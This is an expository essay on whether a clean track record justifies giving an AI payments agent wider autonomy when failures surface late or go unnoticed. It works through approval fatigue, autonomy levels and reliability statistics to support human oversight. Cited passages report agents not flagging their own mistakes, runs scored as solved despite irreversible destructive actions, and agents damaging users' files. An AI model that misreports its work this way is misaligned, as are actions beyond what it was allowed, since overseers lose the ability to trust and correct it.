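# Justifying wider autonomy for AI agents from a track record when failures appear late

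## What a track record is and why some failures come late

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending payments or changing code, as well as producing text. Its autonomy is the range of actions its deployer lets it take without a person approving each one. Widening that autonomy means no longer requiring approval for some class of action.

The usual argument for giving an AI agent wider autonomy is its track record, meaning the log of its past actions and what people know so far about how each turned out. The log entry is complete as soon as the agent has acted, but people may not learn the outcome for weeks, and sometimes they never do. A clean record therefore means that nobody has observed a failure yet, which is a weaker claim than that no failure occurred.

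Suppose a company gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers. The agent checks each invoice against the purchase order and prepares a bank transfer, which a clerk reviews and approves. The agent makes 20 payments a day, so after 30 days it has made 600. All of them appear correct, since the bank has returned none, no supplier has complained and the clerk has not had to reject any. The head of accounts now proposes to stop requiring the clerk's approval, and the finance director has to decide whether to agree.

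### Why approval wears thin

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort such arrangements into five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant, and the agent leads the work but asks for the user's preferences and expertise. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these five levels to grade agents that companies build for themselves, and traces the idea of such a scale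 back to a ten-level one for operating undersea vehicles remotely.

The payments agent sits at level 4, and the proposal would take it most of the way to level 5. Feng and colleagues argue above all that an agent's level is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. So the agent's skill doesn't oblige the finance director to raise its level, and she needs a reason to do so.

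One reason is that approval is slow. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The other reason is that people stop reading the requests carefully. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had grown less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

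Measured behaviour looks worse than the self-reports. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt, partway through, showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing manual prompts with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects.

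In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one by one let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were shown (40.3%). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes "approval fatigue" to users having to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy and trying to foresee what each step might cause. The prompts can also be at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the user did get a prompt, but it showed the command and not its effect on the files.

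This is a fair argument for dropping the clerk's click, which takes time and adds less safety than it appears to. But the record is also weaker if she approves by reflex, because she has not checked all 600 payments, and her never having rejected one is thin evidence that every payment was right. Salerno and colleagues similarly tell designers of permission systems that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that software should not treat it as a settled preference.

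### How much autonomy users grant

People already reason loosely from track records. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows the same drift on a larger scale. It draws on nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running code) by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, and on whole sessions of Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions put Claude Code on full auto-approve, with no manual approval, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, although the median stayed around 45 seconds.

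Some of the rise in auto-approval came from users eventually changing a default they disliked. Claude Code at that time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic changed this default for many users in August 2026, when it began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in a mode where an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions.

The figures most relevant to track records come from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest category of task doubled. Anthropic infers from this, and from the smooth growth of the longest stretches of autonomous work, that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that the models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

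That may be true, but the intervention count is weak support for it. Users intervene when they notice something, so the count falls if the agent makes fewer mistakes, but also if users stop looking. Against the second possibility, Anthropic points out that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than beginners do, in about 9% of turns against 5%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this reading and describes oversight as changing form with experience, not vanishing. The higher rate is decent evidence that experienced users are still paying attention. But Anthropic concedes that they may simply take on harder tasks, and people also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes (17% of the time because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much).

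Even an attentive user can interrupt only for a fault that appears while they are watching. The success rate does not make up for this, because Claude itself classified the sessions as successes or failures. If code from a December session broke something in March, neither number would change. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, whereas checking an agent's output in finance, law or medicine may take significant effort. Supplier payments are among the harder kinds of work to check.

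### The parts of the failure delay

A late failure is an action that looked successful when the agent took it but that someone later finds to be wrong. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

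In that story the person who notices is also the person who decides what the assistant may do next. In a company these are usually different people, so the failure delay has to run from the action to the moment when whoever decides on autonomy knows of the failure. It has four parts, and they add up:

failure delay = time until the fault takes effect + time until someone notices + time to trace it to the agent + time until the decision-maker hears

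Suppose that on day 3 the payments agent pays one invoice twice because the supplier sent it both by email and through a web portal. This fault takes effect the same day, when the money leaves the account. Other faults take effect later. If the agent pays the right supplier but books the payment against the wrong invoice, there is no harm until that other invoice falls due, still unpaid, perhaps weeks later, and the supplier charges a late fee.

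The clerk doesn't find the duplicate payment until day 31, when she compares the company's books with the supplier's statement at the month-end reconciliation. The bank had no reason to stop either transfer, and the supplier has little incentive to report the extra payment quickly.

She does not yet know that the agent was responsible. A colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, or the supplier may have billed two deliveries under one number. She checks the payment log and traces the problem to the agent on day 35. She then asks for the money back and closes the case. Her routine does not include telling the finance director, who hears of it on day 42 at the director's monthly meeting with the accounts department. The failure delay is 39 days: 0 for the fault to take effect, 28 for noticing, 4 for tracing and 7 for telling.

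If the director had decided on day 30, she would have seen 600 payments with no known errors. She would have seen the same record if the agent had paid ten invoices twice, because the reconciliation that catches duplicates had not happened yet. The payments were also more recent than "30 days of experience" suggests, since their ages that day ranged from a few hours to 29 days and averaged about two weeks.

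*Failure as a Process* (2026) follows coding agents step by step and distinguishes when the decisive error occurs, when the run can no longer be saved, and when the first symptom appears. In one run, the agent tried to change folders at step 2 and assumed it had succeeded because there was no output. By step 6 it was committed to building a website in the wrong place, but the first error message didn't appear until step 23. The whole delay fell within a single session, so the cause is fairly easy to find in the log.

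Delays in a working system can be much longer. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and Wu estimates that finding them took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them. In the 60-day case, a backup kept failing, and the investigation went through six wrong explanations before the operating system's audit log showed that a security restriction was blocking the job. The same restriction had been blocking the diagnostic tools, whose empty output was recorded as "normal".

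### Late failures and silent failures

The company was certain to find the duplicate payment, because it reconciles its accounts every month. But if the agent overlooks a 2% discount for early payment and pays an invoice in full, the bank transfer, the ledger and the supplier's statement will all agree. Someone would have to reread the contract to find the mistake, and nobody has a reason to do that. This is a silent failure, meaning one that raises no alarm and that people may never notice. The company can't rely on suppliers to report such mistakes, because a supplier will complain about an underpayment but may not mention an overpayment.

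*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways in which people and agents fail each other, uses one label, "failure goes undetected", for any error that nobody notices before it affects later actions or other people. That is sensible for interface design, but someone deciding on autonomy has to separate failures that surface late from those that may never surface, because waiting helps only with the first kind. If the finance director puts off her decision until day 60, the first month's duplicates will have reached her. The missed discounts will not have, and waiting another month would not reveal them. The relevant measure for such failures is the detection probability, the chance that anyone ever notices a failure.

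The agent's own account of its work often doesn't reveal its mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never flagged it in its reasoning. Between 3 and 14 runs were counted as solved even though the agent had taken an irreversible, destructive action along the way. Automated checks can miss just as much. The system Wu studied had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, which kept passing through most of the incidents. About 70% of the discoveries came from a person noticing something odd in the system's messages. Wu's percentages come from one system with one unusually attentive owner, and the AI model that helped run the system also drafted the paper, so they are better read as a case history than as rates to expect elsewhere. But a payments agent's mistakes are, if anything,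 harder to notice, because its output is a bank transfer and a wrong transfer looks the same as a right one.

Like any track record, Wu's collection also omits failures that were still undetected when it was compiled. It includes only incidents that someone had found and explained by the end of the study, so 60 days is only the longest silence that ended in time to be counted.

The finance director is in the same position on day 30. Some of her 600 payments may be duplicates that the reconciliation hasn't caught yet, some may be overpayments that will never be discovered, and quite possibly all 600 are fine. If every failure appeared immediately, she could easily use the count to calculate an upper limit on the agent's failure rate. But some failures appear late or never, and she still has to tell the head of accounts what 600 apparently clean payments justify.

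## What a clean record shows when every failure is seen at once

Suppose for now that the finance director learns of every mistake on the day the agent makes it. Her 600 clean payments are then all correct, but she still doesn't know how often the agent fails, because luck can produce a clean run too. An agent that gets one payment in a thousand wrong has a 55% chance of making 600 in a row without a mistake.

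### The bound from zero failures

Let e be the chance that the agent gets any one payment wrong. Assume that e stays the same throughout and that the outcome of one payment has no bearing on the next. The chance of N correct payments in a row is then (1 − e)^N. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes, and by convention statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

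(1 − e)^N = 0.05

This is the upper confidence bound at 95%. For 10 clean payments it is 25.9%, and for 600 it is 0.5%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating e in one's head. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small e the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e, so the equation reduces to e ≈ 3/N. This gives 0.5% for 600 payments. For 10 payments it gives 30%, which is a little too high. A clean run of any length is therefore still compatible with an agent that makes, on average, three mistakes in a run of that length. The payments agent made no mistakes in its first 30 days, but its true rate may still be three wrong payments a month.

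After ten clean actions, the most natural single estimate of the failure rate is zero. But ten actions are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time, which is why the bound is as high as 25.9%. People easily misread that bound as the chance that the next action fails.

The "95%" is also easy to misread. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that a classical confidence statement is about the test, and means that software worse than the stated limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't make software that has passed 95% likely to be good. If a vendor sent the director a hundred agents that all get slightly more than 0.5% of payments wrong, up to five would typically get through 600 payments without a mistake, and every agent that passed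 would be bad.

### Promotion thresholds and resets

An organisation can also use the equation to work out, from the failure rate it can tolerate, how many clean actions to require before it stops approving each one. Taneja and Weber (2026) do this in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* for a gate that intercepts each command an agent is about to run and determines whether a person must approve it. They work for Pheo, the company that builds the gate. The gate keeps a separate count, which they call a lane, for each combination of a resource and a type of action. An agent can therefore qualify to edit documentation in a code repository without approval while still needing approval to change the business logic there.

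The number of clean actions required is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e), rounded up. The first three columns below are from Taneja and Weber, and the last applies their reset formula to a better agent.

| Tolerable failure rate | Clean actions required in a row | Average reviews needed if the agent's true rate equals the tolerance | Average reviews needed if its true rate is a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
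| 10% (documentation, tests) | 29 | 202 | 34 |
| 5% (ordinary shell commands) | 59 | 392 | 69 |
| 2% (business logic, dependencies) | 149 | 965 | 174 |
| 0.5% (illustration only) | 598 | 3,807 | 697 |

By this standard, the payments agent qualifies at a tolerance of 0.5%, with two more payments than it needs. Taneja and Weber argue against the flat rule of "ten clean approvals", which they call common. That rule requires between a third and a fifteenth of the evidence in the first three rows. They admit that their own product still ships with ten as its default. They also never allow some types of action to qualify, such as deleting a repository, and they concede that a count of approved actions is partly evidence about the reviewer.

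The two right-hand columns are longer than the minimum because a single rejection resets the gate's counter to zero. If p is the chance that an action is clean, the agent needs an average of (1 − p^N) / ((1 − p) p^N) reviews to complete a run of N clean actions. Taneja and Weber present the third column, six to seven times the minimum, as the number of reviews their thresholds really require. That seems too pessimistic, because it describes an agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit, and nobody should be in a hurry to promote such an agent. An agent that fails a tenth as often as a 0.5% tolerance allows needs 697 reviews on average, only about 17% more than the minimum.

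Resets also give an agent repeated chances to pass. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but because it can start again after every failure, it will eventually pass. At 20 payments a day, this would take a little over six months on average. The 95% confidence applies only to a single run fixed in advance, so an operator who waits for the first long enough streak has weaker evidence.

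The operator could keep the whole history instead. Suppose the agent's only mistake was payment 500. Under the reset rule, it needs 598 more clean payments. If the operator also counts the first 500, the same equation, adjusted for one failure, requires about 950 payments in total, or about 450 more. Taneja and Weber consider a score that uses the whole history but prefer the reset, partly because an auditor can check it by counting.

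A better reason for resetting is that people tend to change an agent after it makes a mistake. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the earlier data obsolete. The repair can also introduce a new fault. If the clerk only corrects payment 500, the first 499 payments are still good evidence, but if she rewrites the agent's instructions, those payments were in a sense the work of a different agent.

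### A quarter's payments and a hundred permissions

A low failure rate per payment can still produce many failures. The agent makes 1,800 payments in a 90-day quarter, so at a failure rate of 0.5% it would get nine wrong on average. With a failure rate of e per action, the chance of at least one mistake in n actions is 1 − (1 − e)^n, which here is more than 99.9%. Taneja and Weber give the same warning and advise operators to decide first how many failures per quarter they will accept, then derive the threshold from that number.

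If the director can accept an average of one wrong payment a quarter from the payments agent, she needs to show an error rate below 1 in 1,800. By the rule of three, that takes about 5,400 clean payments, or nine months. If she instead wants 95% confidence that the chance of *any* wrong payment in a quarter is below 10%, she needs about 51,000 clean payments, which would take seven years.

Testing many permissions at once creates the opposite problem. Each lane in Taneja and Weber's scheme has its own 5% chance of promoting an agent that is exactly at the tolerated limit. With 100 lanes, they say, an operator should expect about five wrong promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. These are worst-case figures, which hold only if the agent is at the limit in every lane. An agent that is far better than the limit in most lanes will produce few wrong promotions, but the operator doesn't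 know which case applies.

The standard correction divides the 5% chance of error equally among the 100 lanes, giving each 0.05%. Each lane then needs 149 clean actions instead of 59 at a tolerance of 5%, and 1,517 instead of 598 at a tolerance of 0.5%.

Splitting a permission also leaves less evidence for each part. Suppose the head of accounts proposes ten separate permissions, by type of supplier, and the 600 payments divide evenly among them. Each permission then has only 60 payments as evidence, which gives a bound of 4.9%. Pooled, the 600 payments give a bound of 0.5%, but only for the mixture as a whole. For example, the agent could be poor at paying foreign suppliers, and the pooled count would not show it if few of the payments went to them.

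### Adding what the director already believes

The bound doesn't give the probability that the next payment will go wrong, which is what the director would most like to know. To work that out, she needs a starting belief about the failure rate as well as the record. Bayesian inference uses the record to update this starting belief, called the prior, into a new belief, called the posterior.

The usual choice of prior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They work like an imaginary earlier record with a failures and b successes. After N real actions without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is

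a / (a + b + N)

Setting both parameters to 1 makes every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely at the start. The chance of failure on the next action is then 1/12, or 8.3%, after ten clean actions, and 1/602, or 0.17%, after 600. After 600 clean actions, the director would be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 0.5%. This limit is nearly the same as the classical bound, but the 95% is now the probability that the failure rate is below it, which the classical method does not give.

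Under the same prior, the chance that N clean actions will be followed by M more is (N + 1) / (N + M + 1). The payments agent has even odds of making another 600 payments without a mistake, and about one chance in four of getting through the next quarter without one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derive the equivalent rule for systems that run continuously. An observer who starts out ignorant and sees a system run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run equally long again without failing.

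The weakness of this method is that the result depends on the choice of imaginary record. Setting both parameters to 0.1 also seems to assume no knowledge of the failure rate, since the average rate under that prior is still 50% and the imaginary record is even shorter. Yet after the same 600 payments, the chance of failure on the next one is 0.017%, ten times lower than before. The record can't show which prior is right. Zhao and colleagues object to Beta priors for rare, catastrophic failures for this reason. They argue that the exact form of the prior matters little when the data contain plenty of failures, but that any particular form is questionable when there are few or none.

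Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains how it works. The assessor states only what she can defend about the failure rate, rather than a whole prior distribution. For instance, she might say she is 75% confident that the rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that least supports the claim she wants to make.

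If her claim is that the failure rate is below 0.5%, it is easy to see what the least favourable prior looks like. It puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that still counts as good. It puts the other 25% just above 0.5%, because of all the bad agents, that one is the most likely to have produced a clean record. Write θ for her starting confidence, g for the good rate and b for the limit. Her confidence after N clean payments is then at least

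θ(1 − g)^N / [θ(1 − g)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^N]

With 600 clean payments this comes to 98%. Starting at 50% would have given 95%, and starting at 10% only 68%. If she can't defend any starting confidence, the result stays at zero however long the record grows. So the method still depends on a prior, but the prior is one number that the director can argue about with her colleagues. She might base it on tests with old invoices, or on how the same agent has performed at other companies.

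A prior that is cautious for one claim needn't be cautious for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst case for a different claim, that the next m uses will all succeed. Suppose the director asks about the next 1,800 payments, again starting from 75% confidence. The worst case is now a bad agent that fails about once in 1,050 payments. It has a better than even chance of getting through 600 payments without a mistake, but only an 18% chance of getting through another 1,800. Allowing for that possibility, she can claim at least a 73% chance of a clean quarter. The uniform prior gave 25% from the same record, and the difference comes entirely from what she believed beforehand.

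### When the payments resemble one another

The 600 payments are almost certainly not independent tests, although the reasoning so far assumes they are. Suppose the company has 40 suppliers, each sends invoices in a fixed format, and the agent either reads a given format correctly every time or misreads it every time. Then only the first invoice from each supplier provides new information, so the record amounts to 40 tests. The director can say with 95% confidence only that the agent would misread no more than 7.2% of formats like these.

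Real cases fall somewhere between full independence and mere repetition. To describe them, Salako and Zhao use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz, which adds one parameter to the failure rate x: the chance λ that a failure follows directly after a failure. The probability of n successes in a row becomes

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

When λ equals x, one failure doesn't make another more likely, and the formula reduces to the usual (1 − x)^n. When λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − x, so any number of successes counts as one. For the payments agent, a λ of 0.5 would roughly double the bound, to about 1%. A λ of 0.9, meaning that mistakes come in runs of ten on average, would raise it to 4.7%, and the 600 payments would provide as much evidence as about 62 independent ones.

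The director can't estimate λ from her own record, because a record with no failures contains no information about how failures cluster. Salako and Zhao put this uncertainty into the prior. The assessor states how confident she is that outcomes are positively correlated, and conservative Bayesian inference again finds the worst case consistent with that confidence.

Beyond a certain point, further clean actions make the assessor less confident. Suppose the director, who is 75% confident in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, also has a 5% suspicion that the payments are correlated. After 600 clean payments, the least confidence she can justify in a failure rate below 0.5% is 92%, compared with 98% without that suspicion. This minimum peaks at about 93% after roughly 1,000 clean payments and falls to 85% by 10,000.

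Even a good agent, if it fails once in 10,000 payments, will probably have failed at some point in a long enough record. A bad agent whose outcomes are strongly correlated could keep succeeding indefinitely, so the longer the streak lasts, the better it fits the bad agent. Salako and Zhao suggest, for example, that the test cases may be unusually easy or that the checks may be missing some failures. In some of their scenarios, an assessor can be more confident after seeing a few isolated failures than after seeing none.

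The exception is software that might contain no faults at all. The assessor should expect a long clean record from such software, so the record never counts against it. Salako and Zhao think freedom from faults is plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for self-driving cars, because those rely on machine learning to do a complicated job. The exception doesn't cover a payments agent built on a language model either, for the same reason.

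This worst case is deliberately severe, and 600 payments is well short of the point where the curve turns down. But it suggests that the director would use her time better by checking whether the record covers different suppliers, currencies and invoice formats than by waiting for more payments, because that kind of variety makes the payments separate tests.

### Failure rates too low for any record to show

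Some failures must be so rare that no practical amount of failure-free operation could show that they are. Engineers debated this problem for aircraft software in the early 1990s. Civil aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Under Littlewood and Strigini's even-odds rule, an observer with no other evidence would have to see a system run without failure for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

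Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by calculating how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

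Repairing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the system had run for 22 times its estimated average time between failures. By the 130th, that ratio had risen to 71, so each gain in reliability took more testing than the one before. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving many that each cause failures very rarely. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults produced an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

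The same arithmetic applies to supplier payments as to aircraft, though a failure does less harm. The director may worry little about a duplicate payment but a lot about the agent sending the company's entire cash balance to a fraudster. To show that this happens less than once in a million payments, she needs three million clean ones, which would take 410 years at 20 a day.

Testing away from live operation can shorten the wait. Butler and Finelli found that a system that handles only one input a month could in theory meet their standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A payments agent is a slow system of this kind, and it could work through thousands of old invoices overnight. But somebody has to know the right answer for every invoice, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers often takes longer than running the system. Looking back in *Validation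 of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They say the doubt is now about whether the test set-up and its answer key can be trusted.

The main reply to the argument is that nobody relies on the operating record alone, since engineers also know how a system was designed, who built it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini considered this reply in 1993 and found that combining the evidence helps, but not dramatically. To justify a claim of a million hours from a thousand hours of testing, an assessor must more or less believe the claim before the testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini did not set a universal limit, and in 2011 they complained that people kept attributing one to them. How much an assessor can claim depends on the system and the available evidence.

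A more promising version of the reply limits the claim to a short period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that an aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification may supply only about 1,000. But certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying, and the flight tests together with the evidence about the design may be enough for that. Six months of operation without failure then support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

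This reasoning can also work for the payments agent, which under the uniform prior has only a 25% chance of a clean quarter but a 91% chance of three clean days. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator deploys in stages and uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the minimum chance of driving without failure for a limited period ahead.

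However, evidence from an earlier setting can raise confidence only so far. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a self-driving car moves to a new setting. The assessor starts 80% confident that the car meets its target, then sees it complete 200 scenarios in the new setting without failure, which raises the conservative confidence figure to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, where it levels off. To raise it much further, the assessor needs stronger grounds for the initial confidence or more experience in the new setting.

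The aircraft argument also starts from real confidence that the software has no faults of the relevant kind. Nobody can claim that for a language model that reads invoices, though they might for a few lines of ordinary code around the model. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which designers could never assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands and had to use separate mechanisms to achieve anything safer.

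The finance director's equivalent is a rule in the banking software that refuses any transfer above a fixed amount or to an account that isn't on an approved list. A programmer can inspect and test a rule like that thoroughly in an afternoon. With the rule in place, the agent can no longer send the whole cash balance to a fraudster in one transfer, so the director needs the 600 payments only as evidence about ordinary mistakes.

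## How delayed and unnoticed failures weaken the count

The bound of 0.5% depends on the finance director hearing of every mistake on the day the agent makes it. In practice, she has had almost no time to hear of a wrong payment made yesterday, and she will never hear of some wrong payments. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that yesterday's payments were correct, and rather stronger evidence for payments from four weeks ago. A better count gives each payment a weight between 0 and 1, according to how likely she would be to know by now if it had gone wrong.

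### The effective record size

The weight is *d* × *F*(*a*). The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that anyone ever notices a mistake, and *F*(*a*) is the share of noticed mistakes that the director knows about by the time the payment is *a* days old.

If the agent gets a payment wrong with probability e, the chance that she already knows of a mistake in it is e × d × F(a). The payment therefore looks clean with probability 1 − e × d × F(a), which covers both correct payments and wrong ones she hasn't heard about. Multiplying these probabilities over all the payments gives the chance of a clean record. When the failure rate is small, the logarithm of each factor is close to −e × d × F(a), so the 95% bound becomes

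e ≈ 3 / (sum of d × F(a) over all actions)

The sum is the effective record size, the number of fully observed actions that would provide as much evidence as the actual, partly observed record. It replaces N in the rule of three.

Suppose the failure delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so an undiscovered mistake has the same chance of surfacing in the next day, however old it is. F(a) is then 1 − exp(−a/30). A payment made yesterday counts as 0.03 of a payment, one from ten days ago as 0.28 and one from 29 days ago as 0.62. The 600 payments count as about 221 in total, and the bound rises from 0.5% to 1.4%. If half of all mistakes are never noticed, every weight halves and the bound rises to 2.7%.

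| Assumption about mistakes | Effective record size on day 30 | Bound on day 30 | Effective size on day 60, after a 30-day pause | Bound on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director learns of all of them at once | 600 | 0.5% | 600 | 0.5% |
| Exponential delays, mean 30 days | 221 | 1.4% | 460 | 0.65% |
| The same delays, but half never noticed | 110 | 2.7% | 230 | 1.3% |
| Each one surfaces exactly 30 days later | 0 | none | 600 | 0.5% |

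The smaller count also weakens the conservative Bayesian argument. With 600 fully observed payments, the director could be 98% confident that the failure rate was below 0.5%. Starting from the same belief, she could be only 90% confident with an effective record of 221 payments, and 84% confident with 110.

Epidemiologists use nearly the same calculation early in an outbreak, when many of the patients who will die are still alive. Dividing deaths so far by cases so far makes the disease look milder than it is. In *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009) correct for this by treating only a share u of the cases as observed, which means dividing the crude fatality ratio by u. They tried the method on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, taking the delay from first symptoms to death as known, with a mean of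 35.9 days. Using only figures up to 27 March, they estimated that 18.1% of confirmed cases would die (95% interval 10.5% to 28.1%). The final figure was 17.2%, or 302 deaths among 1,755 cases. In the very first days of the outbreak, the method's estimates were too high.

This is good evidence that the arithmetic works when the delay is known. But a death is hard to overlook, and Nishiura and colleagues say that their method corrects only for delay, not for undiagnosed infections. The director has to deal with both delayed and unnoticed failures.

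### Waiting for the record to mature

Suppose the agent makes no payments for 30 days after the first 600, and no mistakes turn up in that time. The payments are then 30 to 60 days old and count as about 460, which lowers the bound to 0.65%. If the agent instead keeps working under the clerk's approval, it will have made 1,200 payments by day 60. If no mistakes have turned up in any of them, they count as about 681, and the bound is 0.44%. The first 600 payments contribute about 460 either way, so the director can let the record mature by delaying her decision, without stopping the agent.

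Waiting only helps with mistakes that people eventually notice, though. If delays are exponential with a mean of 30 days, about 95% of those mistakes surface within 90 days. A payment that old is a matured action, meaning that nearly all the failures anyone will ever notice would have surfaced by then. If people notice only half of all mistakes, even a fully matured record of 600 payments counts as 300, and more waiting cannot bring the bound below 1%.

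How long to wait depends on how the delays are distributed as well as on their average. If every mistake surfaced exactly 30 days after the payment, the average delay would be the same as before, but on day 30 no payment would be old enough to count, so the record would be compatible with an agent that gets every payment wrong. A day later, the first 20 payments would count and the bound would be 14%. By day 60 all 600 would count in full, more than under the exponential delays.

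Accounting work tends to follow the calendar, which makes the delays even more uneven. The duplicate payment from day 3 came to light at the reconciliation on day 31 and reached the director at her meeting on day 42. Any other duplicate from the first month would reach her at the same meeting, whether the agent had made it on day 1 or day 30. Her record therefore goes from no evidence about duplicates on day 41 to evidence from 600 payments on day 42, and she has to put off the decision by the full 12 days to gain any of it. The relevant date is the one on which she hears of a mistake. If she used the date on which the clerk found it, she would count the lack of reports in the payments' favor when the clerk might already have found mistakes among them.

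Hardly anyone would ever notice a missed discount, however, so d is close to zero and the 600 payments count as almost none, on day 42 or any other day. A single calculation for all mistakes hides this, because it averages d and F over the kinds of mistake, weighted by each kind's share of the agent's mistakes, and the director doesn't know those shares. It is safer to calculate a separate effective record size for each kind of mistake she cares about.

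### Why growing use keeps a record young

At a constant 20 payments a day, the share of payments that count slowly rises. It would reach about 92% after a year, with the same mean delay of 30 days and every mistake eventually noticed. But an agent that does well usually gets more work, so many of its payments are always recent.

Suppose the number of payments a day doubles every D days. Half of all the payments the agent has ever made are then less than D days old, and this stays true however long it has been running. The ages of past payments follow an exponential distribution with mean D/ln 2, or about 1.44 D. A noticed mistake has already surfaced if its delay is shorter than the payment's age. When both times are exponential, and the mean delay is M, the chance of that is

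counted share = 1 / (1 + M ln 2 / D)

If some mistakes go unnoticed, the counted share must also be multiplied by d. With a mean delay of 30 days, the counted share is 59% if payments double every 30 days, 42% if they double every 15 days and 25% if they double every week. The share doesn't improve while this growth continues. The effective record size still grows with the number of payments, so the bound keeps falling. But anyone who divides the known mistakes by the total number of payments will underestimate the failure rate by the same proportion in the third year as in the first.

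In *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019) give an example based on Ebola. If cases double every 20 days and deaths follow notification by nine days on average, the crude fatality ratio is 0.76 times the true ratio, or about 24% too low.

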